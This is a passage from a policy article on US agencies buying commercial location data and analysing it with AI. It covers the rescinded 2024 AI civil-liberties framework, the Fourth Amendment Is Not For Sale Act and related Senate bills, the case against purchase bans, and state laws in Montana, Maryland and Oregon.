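President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 came with a separate framework that barred agencies from using AI to profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech and assembly. It also barred them from inferring someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. For other uses with serious consequences for individuals, agencies had to assess the risks in advance, test the system, ensure that a human could oversee it and list the use in an annual inventory.

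The ban on tracking people for exercising their rights was the closest thing in federal policy to a rule against the protest search, and it applied to the model's analysis no matter how the agency got the data. An agency would have broken the rule by compiling a list of everyone at a lawful demonstration just because they attended. But the ban covered only tracking done "solely" for that reason, so an agency with another reason could still run the search, as it could under the 2024 framework on purchased data.

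Memorandum 11 rescinded both documents, removing a specific prohibition and a set of required tests. Its own provisions on civil liberties and surveillance mostly refer agencies to existing law, and how that law applies to purchased data is disputed. The older statutes, the Pentagon's manual and the 2024 framework on purchased data did not come from Biden's AI memorandum and still apply.

Just Security expected a new framework for governing national security AI in September 2026. It is unclear whether the administration finished one on time. Agencies can follow such a framework without publishing it, so the lack of a public announcement is little evidence that it wasn't finished. But secret rules would do little to reassure people whose data agencies have bought.

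### The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act

Congress could settle the question of purchases without waiting for a court or relying on a supplier. The best-known attempt is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. It would amend the Stored Communications Act and close the gap for data brokers by regulating the buyer:

- **The ban.** Law enforcement and intelligence agencies could not give a third party anything of value in exchange for certain records about people in the United States or Americans abroad. The records include location information and data collected from a person's phone or online accounts. Subscription and licence fees count as payment.
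- **Sharing.** Other parts of the government could not buy the records and pass them to those agencies.
- **Evidence.** Prosecutors could not use records obtained in breach of the ban.
- **The alternative.** Agencies that wanted the records would have to obtain a court order.

The bill would clearly forbid the FBI or the Defense Intelligence Agency from buying a year of location records covering one city. ICE also could not subscribe to a search tool like Webloc, because a subscription is a payment. An investigator who applied for a court order instead would have to request much less, such as records of the phones near a broken window during a particular half hour.

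The ban may not cover all of the military, because it names only law enforcement agencies and elements of the intelligence community, and an ordinary military command is neither. U.S. Special Operations Command, which bought data from a prayer app, might argue that it could keep buying such data. It could not give the records to the FBI, but it could ask an AI model its own questions about them.

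The bill also contains no separate rules for AI. This is partly an advantage, because a ban on buying data keeps it away from language models altogether, while rules on queries can miss a model that finds people without being given a name. But the ban would not cover public posts, messages collected through foreign intelligence programs or data that a broker gave away. Because it applies to obtaining records, agencies could also argue that they may keep analysing data they bought before it took effect.

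The House passed the bill on April 17, 2024, by 219 votes to 199, with support from both parties. The Senate never took it up, and it expired with that Congress in January 2025. The year before, the House had amended the annual defence bill to restrict the Pentagon's purchases, a narrower measure that negotiators left out of the final law.

### Broader bills

The Government Surveillance Reform Act, another bipartisan proposal, was still pending when Just Security wrote about it in July 2026. Senator Wyden and Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced an earlier version in November 2023. That version would have limited both government data purchases and surveillance under Executive Order 12333. It would also have required the government to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for Americans' messages, and police to get one before demanding some sensitive records, including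 location and browsing data, from companies.

Lee and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, offered an alternative in March 2024, the Security and Freedom Enhancement Act. It also restricted purchases, but its rule for Section 702 was narrower. Officials could run a search about an American without a warrant and would need one only to read the messages the search found.

All three bills treat the purchase of a city's location records similarly. They differ much more in how they treat data the agency already has.

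| | Buying the city's records | Searching foreign intelligence data for a protester |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Forbidden to police and intelligence agencies | Mostly unaffected |
| Government Surveillance Reform Act (2023 version) | Restricted | Warrant generally needed to search |
| Security and Freedom Enhancement Act (2024 version) | Restricted | Warrant generally needed to read the messages |

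A warrant rule for searches would run into the same difficulty as the existing query rules if an analyst asked a model for all the organisers without naming anyone. Lawmakers could avoid some of that difficulty by requiring agencies to get a court order before using software to identify Americans in bulk data, even if the search names no one. This rule would cover data bought years ago, but it would be harder to enforce than a ban on purchases from brokers, which produce invoices, because the only record of a question to a model may be a log that the agency controls.

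The broader bills would deal with both routes at once, but they also attract more opponents. A member who would vote to stop the FBI from buying location data may not want to add a warrant requirement to Section 702. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

### The case against a ban on purchases

The Biden administration opposed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, arguing mainly that intelligence agencies and police would lose information they rely on. The problem is most serious for worldwide datasets. If an agency buys phone locations to follow foreign soldiers and some of the phones turn out to be in Ohio, the purchase could violate the act even though the agency wasn't seeking data from Ohio.

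This objection has some force because the foreign data can be valuable and a seller may not know whose phone is whose. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it sorted American location records into a separate database after they arrived. If the agency can recognise phones located in the United States, a broker could usually remove them before delivery. Some Americans travelling abroad would remain in the file, and a workable law would need to specify what an agency must do when it finds them. The objection does not support buying data about an American city.

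Supporters of the purchases also point to urgent cases, such as finding a kidnapped child. The law already lets phone companies disclose records voluntarily in an emergency that risks death or serious injury, and police can often get a warrant within hours. A ban on paying brokers would still slow some investigations, as warrant rules generally do.

The administration also objected that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the data, so Americans would gain no privacy and their own government would lose a source of intelligence. The bill would indeed not shrink the market much, but it would limit purchases by the US government, which, unlike an advertiser, can arrest or deport the people in the data.

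Congress has also begun to restrict foreign buyers separately. A week after the House vote, President Biden signed a law that bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts bulk transfers to those countries and two others, and covers precise location data from more than 1,000 American devices. Both measures will be difficult to enforce because brokers resell data so often. Still, they weaken the argument that Congress should let American agencies keep buying the data because it cannot stop foreign agencies from buying it.

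### State laws

Some states have acted while Congress has not. In 2025, Montana passed a law that stops its state and local agencies from buying sensitive electronic data, including precise location records, that they would otherwise need legal process to obtain. EFF called it the first state law to close the data broker loophole for police. A Montana sheriff who wanted location records showing who attended a protest would need a warrant or another legal basis, and could not buy them from a broker.

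Montana cannot impose the same rule on the FBI or the Pentagon, because states generally have no power to regulate how federal agencies operate. They have more power over the companies that sell the data. Maryland prohibits businesses covered by its privacy law from selling sensitive data, including precise locations, and Oregon has banned the sale of precise location data since January 2026. Both bans apply no matter who the seller thinks the buyer is, and even if the user clicked a consent button.

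If the protest in the example took place in Baltimore, a broker covered by Maryland's law could not lawfully sell the residents' location records to an advertiser. A federal agency that bought the records would be buying from a company that was breaking state law. The agency might argue that federal law overrides the state's ban when the federal government is the buyer. It would also have to reconcile the purchase with the intelligence agencies' guidance that publicly available information must be lawfully obtained.
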